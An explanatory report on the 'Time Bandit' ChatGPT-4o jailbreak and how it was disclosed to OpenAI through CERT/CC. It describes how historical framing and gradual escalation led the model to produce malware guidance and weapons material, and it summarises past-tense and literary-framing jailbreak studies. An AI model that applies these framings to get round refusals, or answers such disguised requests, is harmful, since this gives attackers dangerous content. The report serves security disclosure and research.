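# The "Time Bandit" ChatGPT jailbreak and how it was reported to OpenAI

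## Jailbreaks and the ways to report them in late 2024

In November 2024 the AI security researcher David Kuszmar found that setting a conversation in a past era could lead OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o to answer dangerous requests that it normally refused. He could not get OpenAI's attention until December, when the company was contacted by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes flaw reports between researchers and software makers. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) made the flaw, nicknamed Time Bandit, public on 30 January 2025. The case stands out because a chatbot jailbreak went through the same public process as a security flaw in a web browser.

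### Refusals and filters

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets an AI model to produce content its developer trained or set it to refuse. The user types into the ordinary chat window, without breaking into a server or stealing a password. The jailbreak gets past safeguards, the measures meant to stop the model from giving dangerous content. ChatGPT had safeguards both inside and outside the model.

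The safeguard inside the model is a tendency to refuse certain kinds of request, which developers teach it in a late stage of training. OpenAI (2023) reported in a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit that it had trained GPT-4 in this way to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests, after outside testers had probed what the model could do for a hacker. The model tends to refuse requests that resemble the ones it learned to refuse, with no built-in list of banned topics, so it may not refuse a request that looks different enough.

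A moderation filter, which is separate from the model, checks prompts or answers and can remove them. OpenAI's help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that scan prompts, answers and uploaded files, and can warn the user or block the model from responding.

When CERT/CC staff tried the Time Bandit jailbreak, ChatGPT removed their prompt and displayed a notice that it broke the usage policies, then answered it anyway. They got the same result several times in a row. The filter had caught the request, but the model had not refused it. This matters for anyone reporting a jailbreak because fixing one safeguard may leave the other unchanged.

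### How coordinated disclosure works

Someone who finds a flaw in a product can publish it immediately, which lets attackers use it before a fix exists, or tell only the maker, who may then do nothing. The usual compromise in software is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the maker and publishes it after an agreed or fixed time. The two can often manage this themselves, but when they can't, a coordinator such as CERT/CC may step in. CERT/CC describes its procedure roughly as follows.

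1. The finder sends CERT/CC a report and asks for help.
2. CERT/CC staff try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports, because the flaw is minor or because they lack the time.
3. If they take it, they contact the maker and pass the report on.
4. They set an embargo, a period in which all parties keep the details private while the maker works on a fix.
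5. A week or two before the embargo ends, they typically show a draft advisory to the maker and the finder for comment.
6. On the agreed date they publish a vulnerability note, CERT/CC's public advisory, under a number that begins with VU#. Time Bandit is VU#733789.

If a maker does not reply, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes anyway. The finder also gives up some control, because CERT/CC makes the final decision about what appears on its site and when. The finder can still publish independently at any time.

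CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a standard embargo of 45 days, whether or not the maker has a patch. CERT/CC (2000) announced this rule to a security mailing list in nearly the same words, with effect from 9 October of that year. Staff can shorten the period if attackers are already using the flaw, or lengthen it if the repair means changing something fundamental, such as a technical standard. The policy counts the 45 days from the initial report, while CERT/CC's procedural guide counts them from the first attempt to reach the maker. According to the vulnerability note for Time Bandit, CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024. CERT/CC published the note exactly 45 days later.

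CERT/CC says it publishes flaws that have no fix because they come out anyway, often with working attack code, and because finders who see no responsible way to disclose a flaw feel driven to go public to pressure the maker into acting. It does not set a shorter deadline because its staff think 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet.

CERT/CC does this work through *VINCE*, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, a web platform where everyone involved in a case can talk to one another directly. It replaced encrypted email, which CERT/CC had found error-prone at scale. Finders can report a flaw without an invitation or a VINCE account. When choosing cases, CERT/CC staff consider whether a flaw affects several vendors and whether the finder and vendor would benefit from a third party between them. The second consideration fits Kuszmar's situation. He filed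 through VINCE after failing to reach OpenAI directly, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*.

CERT/CC also had some familiarity with AI by then. Its parent body, the Software Engineering Institute, had set up a response team for AI security incidents in 2023, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) describes.

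### OpenAI's own channels

On 11 April 2023, OpenAI announced a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope (OpenAI, 2023). An outside company, Bugcrowd, received the reports and handled the payments, which ranged from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones.

OpenAI's bug bounty programme excluded jailbreaks. BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* reproduced the scope text at length. It excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they also had a verifiable security impact on a service the programme covered. OpenAI's examples of excluded issues began with "Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses" and included getting the model to explain how to do bad things, which fairly describes Time Bandit. OpenAI not only declined to pay for such reports but also stated that "None of these issues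 may be reported through bugcrowd." The company repeated the exclusion in a November 2025 policy on security flaws, so it very probably applied throughout the weeks when Kuszmar was looking for someone to report Time Bandit to.

OpenAI directed people to a separate form for these cases, so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. In the OpenAI forum thread *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, a user identified this as the "model behavior feedback" form and complained that even a thorough report would probably get no reply. The user suggested stock replies such as "duplicate" or "already resolved". In another thread, *How do report a flaw in the ChatGPTs moderation model to OpenAI*, someone with a repeatable bypass asked whom to tell. Another user suggested the thumbs-down button beneath the answer, which had an option for marking it harmful or unsafe. These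 two threads are thin evidence of how OpenAI handled reports internally. Staff may well have read every form, but people who got no reply could not tell whether theirs had been read.

OpenAI also answered email about security, at least when the flaw was a conventional one. On 10 December 2024, six days before CERT/CC made contact about Time Bandit, the security company Tenable wrote to OpenAI to ask for a contact, having found a way around ChatGPT's check for unsafe web links. According to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), OpenAI replied and acknowledged the full report that same day. Tenable then asked for updates six times up to early March, but the only response it recorded was that OpenAI had added another person to the conversation. Tenable published its report with the flaw still unfixed. This suggests that OpenAI's slow handling of reports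 was not limited to jailbreaks.

People who found jailbreaks had other reasons to hesitate before reporting them. The bounty's rules barred them from publicly disclosing what they submitted, which Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, called "shortsighted" in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. She worried that the company might decide not to fix a serious flaw and the public would never hear of it. OpenAI's usage policy also prohibited getting around safeguards, CyberScoop reported, so anyone who submitted a jailbreak was describing their own violation of the policy.

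In July 2023, as part of voluntary commitments coordinated by the White House, OpenAI and other companies agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties. This commitment covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. When OpenAI described its progress that October, it listed the Bugcrowd programme under vulnerabilities found after release, alongside a plan for AI companies to share dangerous findings confidentially with one another. The programme probably met the wording of the commitment, which allowed companies to use existing bug bounties, but it did not accept the public's reports of unsafe behaviour.

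At least one outside organisation, Mozilla, accepted jailbreak reports. Its 0Din programme paid up to $15,000 for critical flaws in AI systems and published a ChatGPT-4o jailbreak on its website, according to SecurityWeek. But Mozilla could not require OpenAI to respond to the reports it received.

### Why jailbreaks fit badly into software reporting

OpenAI gave a largely sound reason for the exclusion: model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and dealing with them often takes substantial research.

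Confirming a jailbreak report can be difficult because a chatbot usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt may produce a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. With ordinary software, a defender can often confirm a flaw without attacking anything, for instance by checking which version is installed. *Securing AI*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that this seems less true of machine-learning systems and that disclosures should therefore make more effort to include working attacks. Testing a jailbreak means running it, perhaps many times, and producing the dangerous material in the process. A report that includes a working jailbreak is also hazardous to share.

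Jailbreaks are also harder to fix than ordinary software bugs. A programmer who learns of a faulty password check can find and rewrite the faulty lines, but a model's learned refusal has no such lines to rewrite. In 2023 a group of researchers that included Zico Kolter warned three AI companies before publishing a paper on automated jailbreaks. Fast Company reported that the companies had time to neutralise the exact attacks in the paper, but not to block attacks of that type in general. Kolter said of further examples, "We have thousands of these." Retraining can also have side effects. One reply in the forum thread about OpenAI's form pointed out that a model taught to resist role-play jailbreaks may become unwilling to play harmless games.

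A weakness may also affect more than one company's models. A later CERT/CC advisory described two jailbreaks that used almost identical wording to get past the safeguards of several companies' models, including ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek. A finder who reported such a jailbreak only to OpenAI would have left the other companies' users exposed. Of the difficulties here, this is the clearest reason to use a coordinator, since much of CERT/CC's work is contacting many companies at once.

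The most direct challenge to the "no discrete fix" argument is *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), by a research manager who has reported a jailbreak to an AI company and the head of a non-profit that tests models for their developers. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They were responding to Google, which had defended a similar exclusion on similar grounds. But they were writing in August 2026, and what defenders could do by then is weak evidence of what OpenAI could have done in 2024. OpenAI's position at the time therefore looks defensible on the narrow question of whether it could fix jailbreaks.

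The need for research is a less convincing reason for having no process that a finder could follow, because a company can still acknowledge the report, say what it intends to do and agree on a publication date. CERT/CC had long dealt with slow repairs by extending the embargo. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee accepted that machine learning needs a specialised approach. Unlike both OpenAI's critics and its defenders, they proposed a structured disclosure process for AI flaws, separate from the one for software, to replace what they called an ad hoc approach. CSET adds that disclosure, which now mainly informs a system's maker, should do more to inform its users. That reason for disclosure applies even when no repair is in sight.

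### The Zero Day Initiative's advisory of December 2023

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaw reports from researchers and passes them to the products' makers, published a formal advisory on a ChatGPT policy bypass a year before Time Bandit got one. *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) describes a flaw in the part of ChatGPT that interprets images. The flaw let a logged-in user get around policy restrictions and obtain text about the subjects of a picture. ZDI credited Demeng Chen with the find and scored it 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale for software flaws. The scale measures harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and has no category for a model producing something it should have refused. ZDI recorded the bypass as a serious loss of confidentiality with no effect on the other two.

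OpenAI replied that this type of model flaw was outside its bug bounty and that it would pass the report to the appropriate team. The next day ZDI told the company that it would publish the case as a "zero-day", a flaw made public before the maker has fixed it, and the advisory appeared on 13 December. ZDI gives two dates for its first report to OpenAI, 21 November and 5 December, so the company had either 22 or eight days' notice, both well short of CERT/CC's 45. ZDI's only suggestion for reducing the risk was that users restrict their interaction with ChatGPT.

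## How Time Bandit got past ChatGPT's safeguards

Kuszmar came across Time Bandit in November 2024 while doing unrelated interpretability research, which studies how AI models arrive at their answers. He noticed that ChatGPT-4o seemed to lose track of time. He told the technology news site BleepingComputer, in an article republished by Digitpatrox as *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics*, that the model was "completely unable to ascertain its current temporal context" unless it ran code to check the clock. This fitted a hypothesis he already had about emergent intelligence and awareness in AI, so he kept probing. He reasoned that a model that relies on the prompt for the date has little defence against a user who manipulates its sense of time.

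Kuszmar said the jailbreak relied on two weaknesses. He used "timeline confusion" for a state in which the model cannot tell which period the conversation belongs to, and "procedural ambiguity" for wording that makes it unclear how the model's rules apply to a request. According to BleepingComputer, together they led ChatGPT to treat a conversation as taking place in the past while still using present-day knowledge, and to answer hypothetical requests that it would normally refuse. CERT/CC added that the user moved gradually towards the forbidden subject. It also used the phrase "procedural ambiguity" in its note without defining it, and elsewhere in the note seems to use "procedural" for this gradual movement.

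### What the testers found

CERT/CC described two routes to the jailbreak. One used ordinary conversation and worked for users who weren't logged in. The other required an account and used ChatGPT's Search function, where web results about a period could help establish the historical setting. The machine-readable version of CERT/CC's note lists the routes as separate vulnerabilities, which seems sensible because fixing one would not necessarily have fixed the other.

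CERT/CC staff had more success with settings in the 1800s and 1900s, but they did not say which other periods they tried or how large the difference was. BleepingComputer's best-known test was set just before that range, in 1789. Its reporters got ChatGPT to give a programmer living then guidance, including code, for writing polymorphic malware, which changes its own code to avoid detection. They did not report whether the code worked. BleepingComputer and Kuszmar also obtained sensitive material on weapons and nuclear topics.

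Kuszmar also tried the method on Google's Gemini. He got past its safeguards only to a limited degree and could not get answers as detailed as ChatGPT's. This is weak evidence that the problem extended beyond OpenAI, and it is of little use in judging whether Gemini was safer in general.

Neither CERT/CC nor BleepingComputer published success rates or sample sizes. SC Media mentioned a success rate of about 20%, but that figure came from the company Pillar Security and covered jailbreaks of language models in general. The tests show that Time Bandit worked on ChatGPT-4o for several people on several subjects, but not how reliably it worked or how it compared with other jailbreaks of the time.

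### Why ChatGPT deleted a prompt and then answered it

ChatGPT deleted CERT/CC's prompt but still answered it, most likely because the moderation filter and the model each received the text and acted on it separately. Removing the prompt from the screen would not have stopped the model from writing an answer. ChatGPT also delivered that answer, so any filter that checked outgoing text must have missed it or failed to block it. OpenAI did not explain the behaviour in its statement to CERT/CC, so this account remains an inference.

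The filter caught CERT/CC's prompt, which is hard to reconcile with CERT/CC's own summary. According to its note, ChatGPT would detect and remove prompts that strayed from the historical period, and the machine-readable version adds that the filters would not block prompts that stayed within it. BleepingComputer regarded such deletions as a partial mitigation, so OpenAI may have tightened the filter before CERT/CC ran its test. CERT/CC did not date the test, so there is no way to check this.

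Putting a request in the past tense can also weaken filters. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that the filters in front of OpenAI's o1 models blocked 78% of harmful requests in the present tense but only 27% of the same requests in the past tense. They had no access to the filters and were not trying to bypass them. A historical framing can therefore weaken both safeguards, though not always on the same request.

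AI companies defend using several safeguards by saying that they back one another up. "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others," an Anthropic spokesperson said in a New York Times article that The Star reprinted under the title *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026). That was true in CERT/CC's test, where the filter still worked but could not affect the answer.

### Was the model confused about time?

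Kuszmar attributes the jailbreak to timeline confusion, meaning that the model could not place itself in the present and its safeguards failed as a result. The rival explanation is that the historical setting disguised dangerous requests in a form that refusal training had not covered, and that the gradual approach made each new request look like a small step from the last. The two explanations differ on whether timeline confusion caused the failure. Procedural ambiguity fits either one, since the training may not have covered wording that obscures how a rule applies.

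Kuszmar was right that a language model's sense of the date is fragile. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models what year it was. They also gave models the opening of a sentence containing a year and checked whether the next verb was past or future. The year at which the preferred tense switches is the model's implied present. When the researchers told one small model that it was a different year, the model repeated that year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tenses matched for only 1.7%. When told it was 1988, the model gave the year as 1988, but its tenses still implied 2022.

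This resembles BleepingComputer's description of a model that treats the conversation as taking place in the past but uses later knowledge. It also suggests that "unable to tell" is too strong, because the tense-linked year barely changed. Results varied among larger models, but no larger Gemma or Qwen model matched the target tense for more than 53.3% of years. The experiments did not include ChatGPT or any dangerous requests, so they don't show whether having two conflicting dates makes a model less likely to refuse.

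The best evidence for the rival explanation predates Kuszmar's discovery of the flaw. In July 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion published tests on several models, including GPT-4o. They took 100 harmful requests and had another model reword each one as a question about the past, up to 20 times. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1% of the direct requests, but to 57% after one rewording and 88% within 20. A second AI judge, told to count only answers with specific details, put the 88% figure at 65%.

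A plain question about the past includes no false date and no reason to doubt the current one. If such a question is enough to defeat the safeguards, timeline confusion is not needed to get past them. The researchers also looked at the reasoning summaries that o1 models displayed during successful jailbreaks. The summaries included statements that the request might be harmful, but the models often answered anyway because it referred to history. That looks like a bad rule about historical questions, and there was no sign that the models had mistaken the year.

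Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tested whether more training would fix this weakness. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on a mixture in which 5% of the examples were refusals of past-tense requests. The success rate of past-tense requests the model had not seen in training fell from 74% to zero. However, the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. The drop in successful attacks supports the idea that the original training lacked such examples, while the increase in mistaken refusals is a reason a company might hesitate to add too many.

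A more recent paper, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025), comes closer to comparing the two explanations directly. It tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on 60 harmful requests in English and Hausa, a West African language. Each request appeared in the present, past and future tenses, and in a more convoluted version that mixed past and future. The table shows the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer in this study and in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's.

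| Framing | GPT-4o, up to 20 attempts (2024) | GPT-5.1, English only (2025) | Three models, both languages (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1% | 38.3% | 60.0% |
| Past | 88% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Future | 61% | 36.7% | 42.8% |
| Mixed past and future | not tested | 60.0% | 71.9% |

The plain past tense was clearly more effective than the mixed framing, which should have worked best if confusion were the main reason the jailbreak succeeded. The comparison is imperfect, because the mixed version was a single convoluted question, while Time Bandit built up its setting over a conversation. Many of the requests also concerned things like exam cheating, which models often answered even when asked directly. Still, this is the closest thing to a test of Kuszmar's idea on leading models, and the result counts against it.

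Framings that have nothing to do with dates work too. The New York Times article describes how researchers in Italy used verse to get past the safeguards of 31 AI systems. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues built on this work in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026). They rewrote known harmful requests as five kinds of literary or scholarly task and put them to 31 models, one message at a time. The direct requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. The AI judges were told to mark doubtful answers as unsafe, which probably inflates the second figure, but hardly enough to explain the gap. The Inception jailbreak, which CERT/CC made public in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) three months after Time Bandit, used a fictitious scenario.

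The role of gradual escalation is harder to judge. Galisai and colleagues point to a general tension between training a model to be helpful and coherent and training it to refuse. A long conversation on one theme plausibly makes the model more likely to continue. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion examined Crescendo, an earlier multi-step jailbreak that in some cases ended with a question about the past, and argued that this last question was often enough by itself. Their results and the literary benchmark both show high success rates without any build-up.

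The test involving a programmer and malware in 1789 fits Kuszmar's account better than the rival one. A question about how people did something in the 1800s can pass for ordinary history, but malware did not exist in 1789, so a model that kept track of the period might have rejected the premise. However, chatbots readily write stories full of anachronisms, and ChatGPT may have treated the programmer as a character in one.

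On balance, the historical disguise explains the jailbreak better than timeline confusion does. It accounts for most of what the testers saw, and the fine-tuning experiment supports it with an intervention as well as a correlation. Timeline confusion may also have helped, but nobody has shown that it did.

Some fairly simple observations could settle the matter:

- Researchers could remind the model of the true date while leaving the historical setting in place. If refusals returned, that would favour Kuszmar. If the model kept answering, the setting itself would be to blame.
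- They could use the two measures of van Adrichem and colleagues during a conversation and check whether refusals fail more often when the model's two dates diverge.
- They could compare a historical setting with an equally long and gradual conversation set in an invented present-day country. Similar success rates would suggest that time had no special role.

CERT/CC and BleepingComputer reported no comparisons of this kind. They aimed to confirm that the flaw existed, which did not require knowing its cause.

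### How serious the flaw was

CERT/CC warned that an attacker could use Time Bandit to get instructions for making weapons or drugs. It also warned that a motivated attacker could mass-produce phishing emails and malware, and hide the activity behind a legitimate service. CERT/CC gave the flaw no severity score, and neither its note nor BleepingComputer's article reports a case of criminals using it. SC Media noted that ChatGPT jailbreaks were a common topic on cybercrime forums, which shows interest in jailbreaks generally but not use of Time Bandit.

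The missing login requirement is the most worrying detail, because AI companies also watch for suspicious activity and ban the accounts responsible, as The Star describes, and a ban is less effective against someone who doesn't need an account. Later events also showed that CERT/CC's concern about scale was reasonable. Anthropic found that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to infiltrate roughly 30 companies and government agencies, though that case involved a different model and has no known link to Time Bandit.

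However, unsafe answers are not always useful to an attacker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found many of the answers they got from o1 models too generic to help much, even though the judges had counted them as successes. Nobody published an expert assessment of the answers about weapons or nuclear topics that Time Bandit produced. Attackers could also use other methods, including the much simpler past-tense method, which was already public and had worked on the same model.

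The flaw was therefore serious enough to report urgently, especially while it was unclear how much dangerous detail ChatGPT would give. The public evidence does not show that it was uniquely dangerous. How long the risk lasted is uncertain, because OpenAI's mitigation and BleepingComputer's later tests did not settle whether the flaw was fixed.

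## From discovery to public advisory, November 2024 to January 2025

Kuszmar discovered Time Bandit in November 2024, but his findings did not reach OpenAI until CERT/CC notified the company on 16 December, between two and six and a half weeks later. Almost everything known about those weeks comes from Kuszmar's own account, given in an interview with BleepingComputer. The news site also tried to contact OpenAI on his behalf, so it is a first-hand source for that attempt but not a neutral observer of the other events.

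Other outlets add little. heise online reported in *ChatGPT* that OpenAI and various US authorities had not listened to Kuszmar, but it relied on the same interview, as did SC Media. OpenAI's public statement did not mention his earlier attempts, so the company's account of this period is missing. From 16 December, CERT/CC's dated records provide a second source.

### Kuszmar's attempts to report the flaw

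Kuszmar first contacted OpenAI but could not reach anyone to disclose the flaw to, and was only referred to Bugcrowd. BleepingComputer did not report whether the referral came from an employee, an automatic reply or a web page. An automatic reply is plausible, since Tenable received one pointing to Bugcrowd that December.

He decided against Bugcrowd because he felt the flaw and the information it could reveal were too sensitive to file with a third party. A convincing report would presumably have had to include either a working method or samples of what ChatGPT had told him about weapons and nuclear topics.

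Kuszmar then contacted the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other government agencies, but none of them helped him. BleepingComputer did not report when he contacted them, what he sent, or whether or how they responded.

CISA's part is the strangest, because it sponsors CERT/CC's advisories, and the note on Time Bandit has "Sponsored by CISA" at its foot. CISA staff could have solved Kuszmar's problem by giving him CERT/CC's address, but as far as his account goes, nobody there did.

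Kuszmar told BleepingComputer that he spent weeks feeling as though something was "crushing" him. He said that he hurt all the time and felt an overwhelming urge to make someone who could act look at the evidence. In CERT/CC's experience, this kind of frustration drives finders to go public, but nothing in BleepingComputer's account suggests that Kuszmar did so before the agreed date.

In December BleepingComputer tried to contact OpenAI for him and got no response. It then referred him to VINCE, CERT/CC's reporting platform, and his report reached OpenAI. BleepingComputer did not date these steps, but if the referral led to CERT/CC's notification, they must have happened between 1 and 16 December. In that case, CERT/CC took the case and contacted OpenAI within about two weeks of the referral, and possibly within days.

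### The 45 days before publication

CERT/CC gave OpenAI its standard 45 days and published its note on 30 January 2025. CERT/CC's guidance for companies that receive a notification allows "some negotiation on the timeline", but there is no sign that OpenAI obtained a different date. The period included Christmas and New Year, which reduced the number of working days OpenAI had.

CERT/CC could also have changed the standard period on its own initiative, since its disclosure policy allows earlier or later publication for especially serious threats. It kept to the ordinary schedule even though, according to its note, attackers could use the flaw to get instructions for making weapons. This was reasonable, because publishing early would have told more people about a working jailbreak before OpenAI had time to respond. Waiting for a complete fix could have delayed publication indefinitely, since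 OpenAI would not commit to a date for one.

OpenAI gave CERT/CC and BleepingComputer nearly the same statement, thanking "you" in the first and "the researcher" in the second for disclosing the findings. In both, the company said it did not want people to use its models for malicious purposes and kept working to make them harder to jailbreak without making them less useful.

In the statement, OpenAI did not describe Time Bandit, explain what it had changed or respond to Kuszmar's difficulty in reaching it. The closing words about usefulness are the most informative part, because they suggest the same trade-off between stopping a jailbreak and answering harmless questions that was seen in the fine-tuning experiment on past-tense requests. They are not evidence that this trade-off delayed a full fix for Time Bandit.

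OpenAI did not answer BleepingComputer in December but gave it this statement for its January article. The company may have responded because the publication date was approaching, or because its press staff had nothing to say about the flaw until CERT/CC had explained it to their colleagues.

### Had OpenAI fixed the flaw?

According to CERT/CC's note, "OpenAI has mitigated this vulnerability." BleepingComputer found that the jailbreak still worked in further tests the day before its article appeared. A mailing-list post at RWTH Aachen University links to the article on 30 January, so those tests took place no later than 29 January. The only mitigations BleepingComputer noticed were partial, such as the deletion of prompts that tried to exploit the flaw, though it acknowledged that there might be others it did not know about. An unnamed source told BleepingComputer that OpenAI was still adding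 improvements against this jailbreak and others but could not commit to fully patching them by a specific date.

The two accounts are compatible if read literally. A mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit but doesn't necessarily remove it, and deleting some prompts would count as one. But the sentence appears under the heading "Solution", so a hurried reader could easily think the problem had been fixed.

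BleepingComputer's account is better evidence of how ChatGPT behaved at the end of January because it is based on a test that can be dated. CERT/CC did not explain how it knew about the mitigation or whether its staff had tried the jailbreak again afterwards. In the statement directly after CERT/CC's sentence about the mitigation, the spokesperson did not claim that OpenAI had mitigated this particular flaw. CERT/CC may have heard that separately from OpenAI. BleepingComputer did not say how often its attempts succeeded, so OpenAI may have made the jailbreak much less reliable without stopping it. Most likely, OpenAI had partly mitigated the flaw by publication day and a determined user could still exploit it.

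In the part of its note reserved for the company, CERT/CC listed OpenAI's status as "Unknown", both overall and for each of the two routes to the jailbreak. Under "Vendor Statement" it wrote "We have not received a statement from the vendor", although the spokesperson's statement appears on the same page.

The simplest explanation is that CERT/CC received the spokesperson's statement another way, such as by email, and nobody at OpenAI filled in the company's own section. CERT/CC staff may also have added the quotation in a later revision without updating the field below it, since the public version is the fourth revision and was last changed about six hours after its first release. Neither explanation is confirmed. The empty field doesn't show that OpenAI ignored CERT/CC, because the company clearly sent some kind of reply.

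The "Unknown" status is similarly uninformative. In the machine-readable version of the note, CERT/CC explains that its advisories support only two statuses, "known affected" and "known not affected". It assigned neither to OpenAI and left the list of products empty, even though its own staff had reproduced the jailbreak on ChatGPT.

CERT/CC released the machine-readable version again on 27 July 2026, with the sentence about mitigation unchanged. The revision history gives only the release date and mentions no new tests or new information from OpenAI, so the file does not confirm that the fix still worked in 2026.

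The note is good evidence of when CERT/CC contacted OpenAI, and that CERT/CC staff reproduced the flaw and credited Kuszmar with reporting it. It can't show when Kuszmar first tried to reach OpenAI, what the company's engineers did during the 45 days or how well their changes worked.

### Other reports to OpenAI in the same weeks

Three other reports from December 2024 and January 2025 suggest that Kuszmar's trouble was not limited to jailbreaks, which OpenAI's bug bounty excluded.

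Tenable contacted OpenAI about two other ChatGPT flaws in December 2024. On 10 December, OpenAI answered the company's email about a way around ChatGPT's link checker within the day. *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* describes the second flaw, which let a website show ordinary content to human visitors while feeding ChatGPT's search feature hidden instructions that would distort its answers. When Tenable asked for a security contact for this flaw on 23 December, it got the automatic reply referring it to Bugcrowd.

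Tenable got past this obstacle because it had learned the right email address from another case. It sent the full report there on 30 December. OpenAI added another person to the conversation on 3 January and acknowledged the report on 13 January, a day after Tenable asked for an update. On 27 January and again on 7 March, OpenAI promised to ask the relevant teams about progress. Tenable published on 24 March with no fix in place.

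The third report concerned the crawler that ChatGPT uses to visit web pages. Benjamin Flesch, a German security researcher, found that an attacker could send OpenAI a single request containing thousands of links to the same website. OpenAI's servers would then visit all of them at once and might overwhelm the site. He rated the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10. AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025) reproduces his own write-up, in which he listed the ways he had tried to report it:

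- He filed a report through Bugcrowd and got no response from OpenAI.
- He wrote to the disclosure address in OpenAI's published contact file and got a message that the mailbox was no longer in use.
- He posted reports and advisories to OpenAI's public code repositories, again without a response.
- He wrote to the company's privacy and support addresses and got replies, which he believed an AI had written, pointing him to a page of frequently asked questions.
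- He tried Microsoft, whose servers the crawler ran on, and got either silence or a "case closed" message.
- He tried Cloudflare, which handled traffic to ChatGPT's website, through the reporting company HackerOne. Staff there closed the report and refused to forward it.

Claburn, a reporter for The Register, also contacted OpenAI twice about the flaw and had received no reply when the article appeared on 19 January. OpenAI later disabled the vulnerable part of its system. According to CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites*, Flesch said the companies had ignored or dismissed his reports until news outlets covered them.

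Flesch's complaint should be discounted somewhat. He found the flaw in January and published his write-up, with working attack code, by 10 January, so OpenAI had at most ten days to respond, while CERT/CC normally allows 45. He is also the only source for who replied. But ten days is enough time to acknowledge a report, and it is hard to excuse OpenAI for listing an email address that didn't work in the file where researchers look up how to report flaws.

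| Report | First approach to OpenAI | First known acknowledgement | State of the flaw at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Bandit (Kuszmar) | November or December 2024 | None known before CERT/CC made contact | Probably partly mitigated |
| Link checker (Tenable) | 10 December 2024 | Same day | Not fixed |
| Search results (Tenable) | 23 December 2024 | 13 January 2025 | Not fixed |
| Crawler (Flesch) | January 2025 | None by 10 January | Not fixed, disabled later |

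The crawler case is the most useful comparison because the flaw was an ordinary programming error, very unlike a jailbreak. Flesch pointed out that standard checks, such as removing duplicate links or limiting their number, would have prevented it, so OpenAI's argument that model safety issues have no discrete fix could not apply. Flesch also used the Bugcrowd channel that Kuszmar had declined, without success.

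The difference may have depended more on who contacted OpenAI. Tenable, an established security company with a working email address, got answers from people, as did CERT/CC and, a year earlier, the Zero Day Initiative. Kuszmar and Flesch, both working as individuals, did not, and neither did two news organisations at first. Four reports are too few to establish a pattern, and researchers who got a prompt fix had less reason to write about it. Still, these cases make it unlikely that the jailbreak exclusion was the only problem.

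### Who was responsible for the delay?

In OpenAI's defence, the company had a reporting channel and Kuszmar chose not to use it. His objection to third parties was not absolute, since he later gave his findings to CERT/CC and discussed them with journalists, who ran the jailbreak themselves. He could have asked Bugcrowd for a secure contact at OpenAI without including the dangerous details. OpenAI also had a separate form for problems with its models' behaviour, but BleepingComputer did not report whether he knew about it or tried it.

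This defence has a weakness, because under OpenAI's own rules Bugcrowd was the wrong place for the report. The bounty page, as TechTarget quoted it, sent such reports to the separate form. Whoever or whatever referred Kuszmar to Bugcrowd therefore sent him to a channel that would probably have rejected his report. He refused for a different reason, but he may have lost little by refusing.

The form would have been the correct choice, but it was poorly suited to an urgent and sensitive report. Kuszmar needed to know that a person had received and understood his evidence, and at least one person on OpenAI's forum expected that submitting the form would get no reply.

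Encrypted email to OpenAI's own security staff would have met his objection better. An April 2025 copy of OpenAI's contact file listed Bugcrowd first but also gave a direct email address and an encryption key. It is unclear whether emailing would have helped him in late 2024. Flesch found the disclosure mailbox out of use in January, and Tenable needed information from an earlier case to find a working address.

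CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives a finder who cannot reach a company two main options, publishing alone or bringing in a coordinator. It also says that companies often become easier to reach after someone has published a flaw or two without them, and Flesch's experience seems to support this. Kuszmar chose a coordinator, the more cautious option, but only after journalists had told him about VINCE. If he had used it in November, he might have avoided most of the delay.

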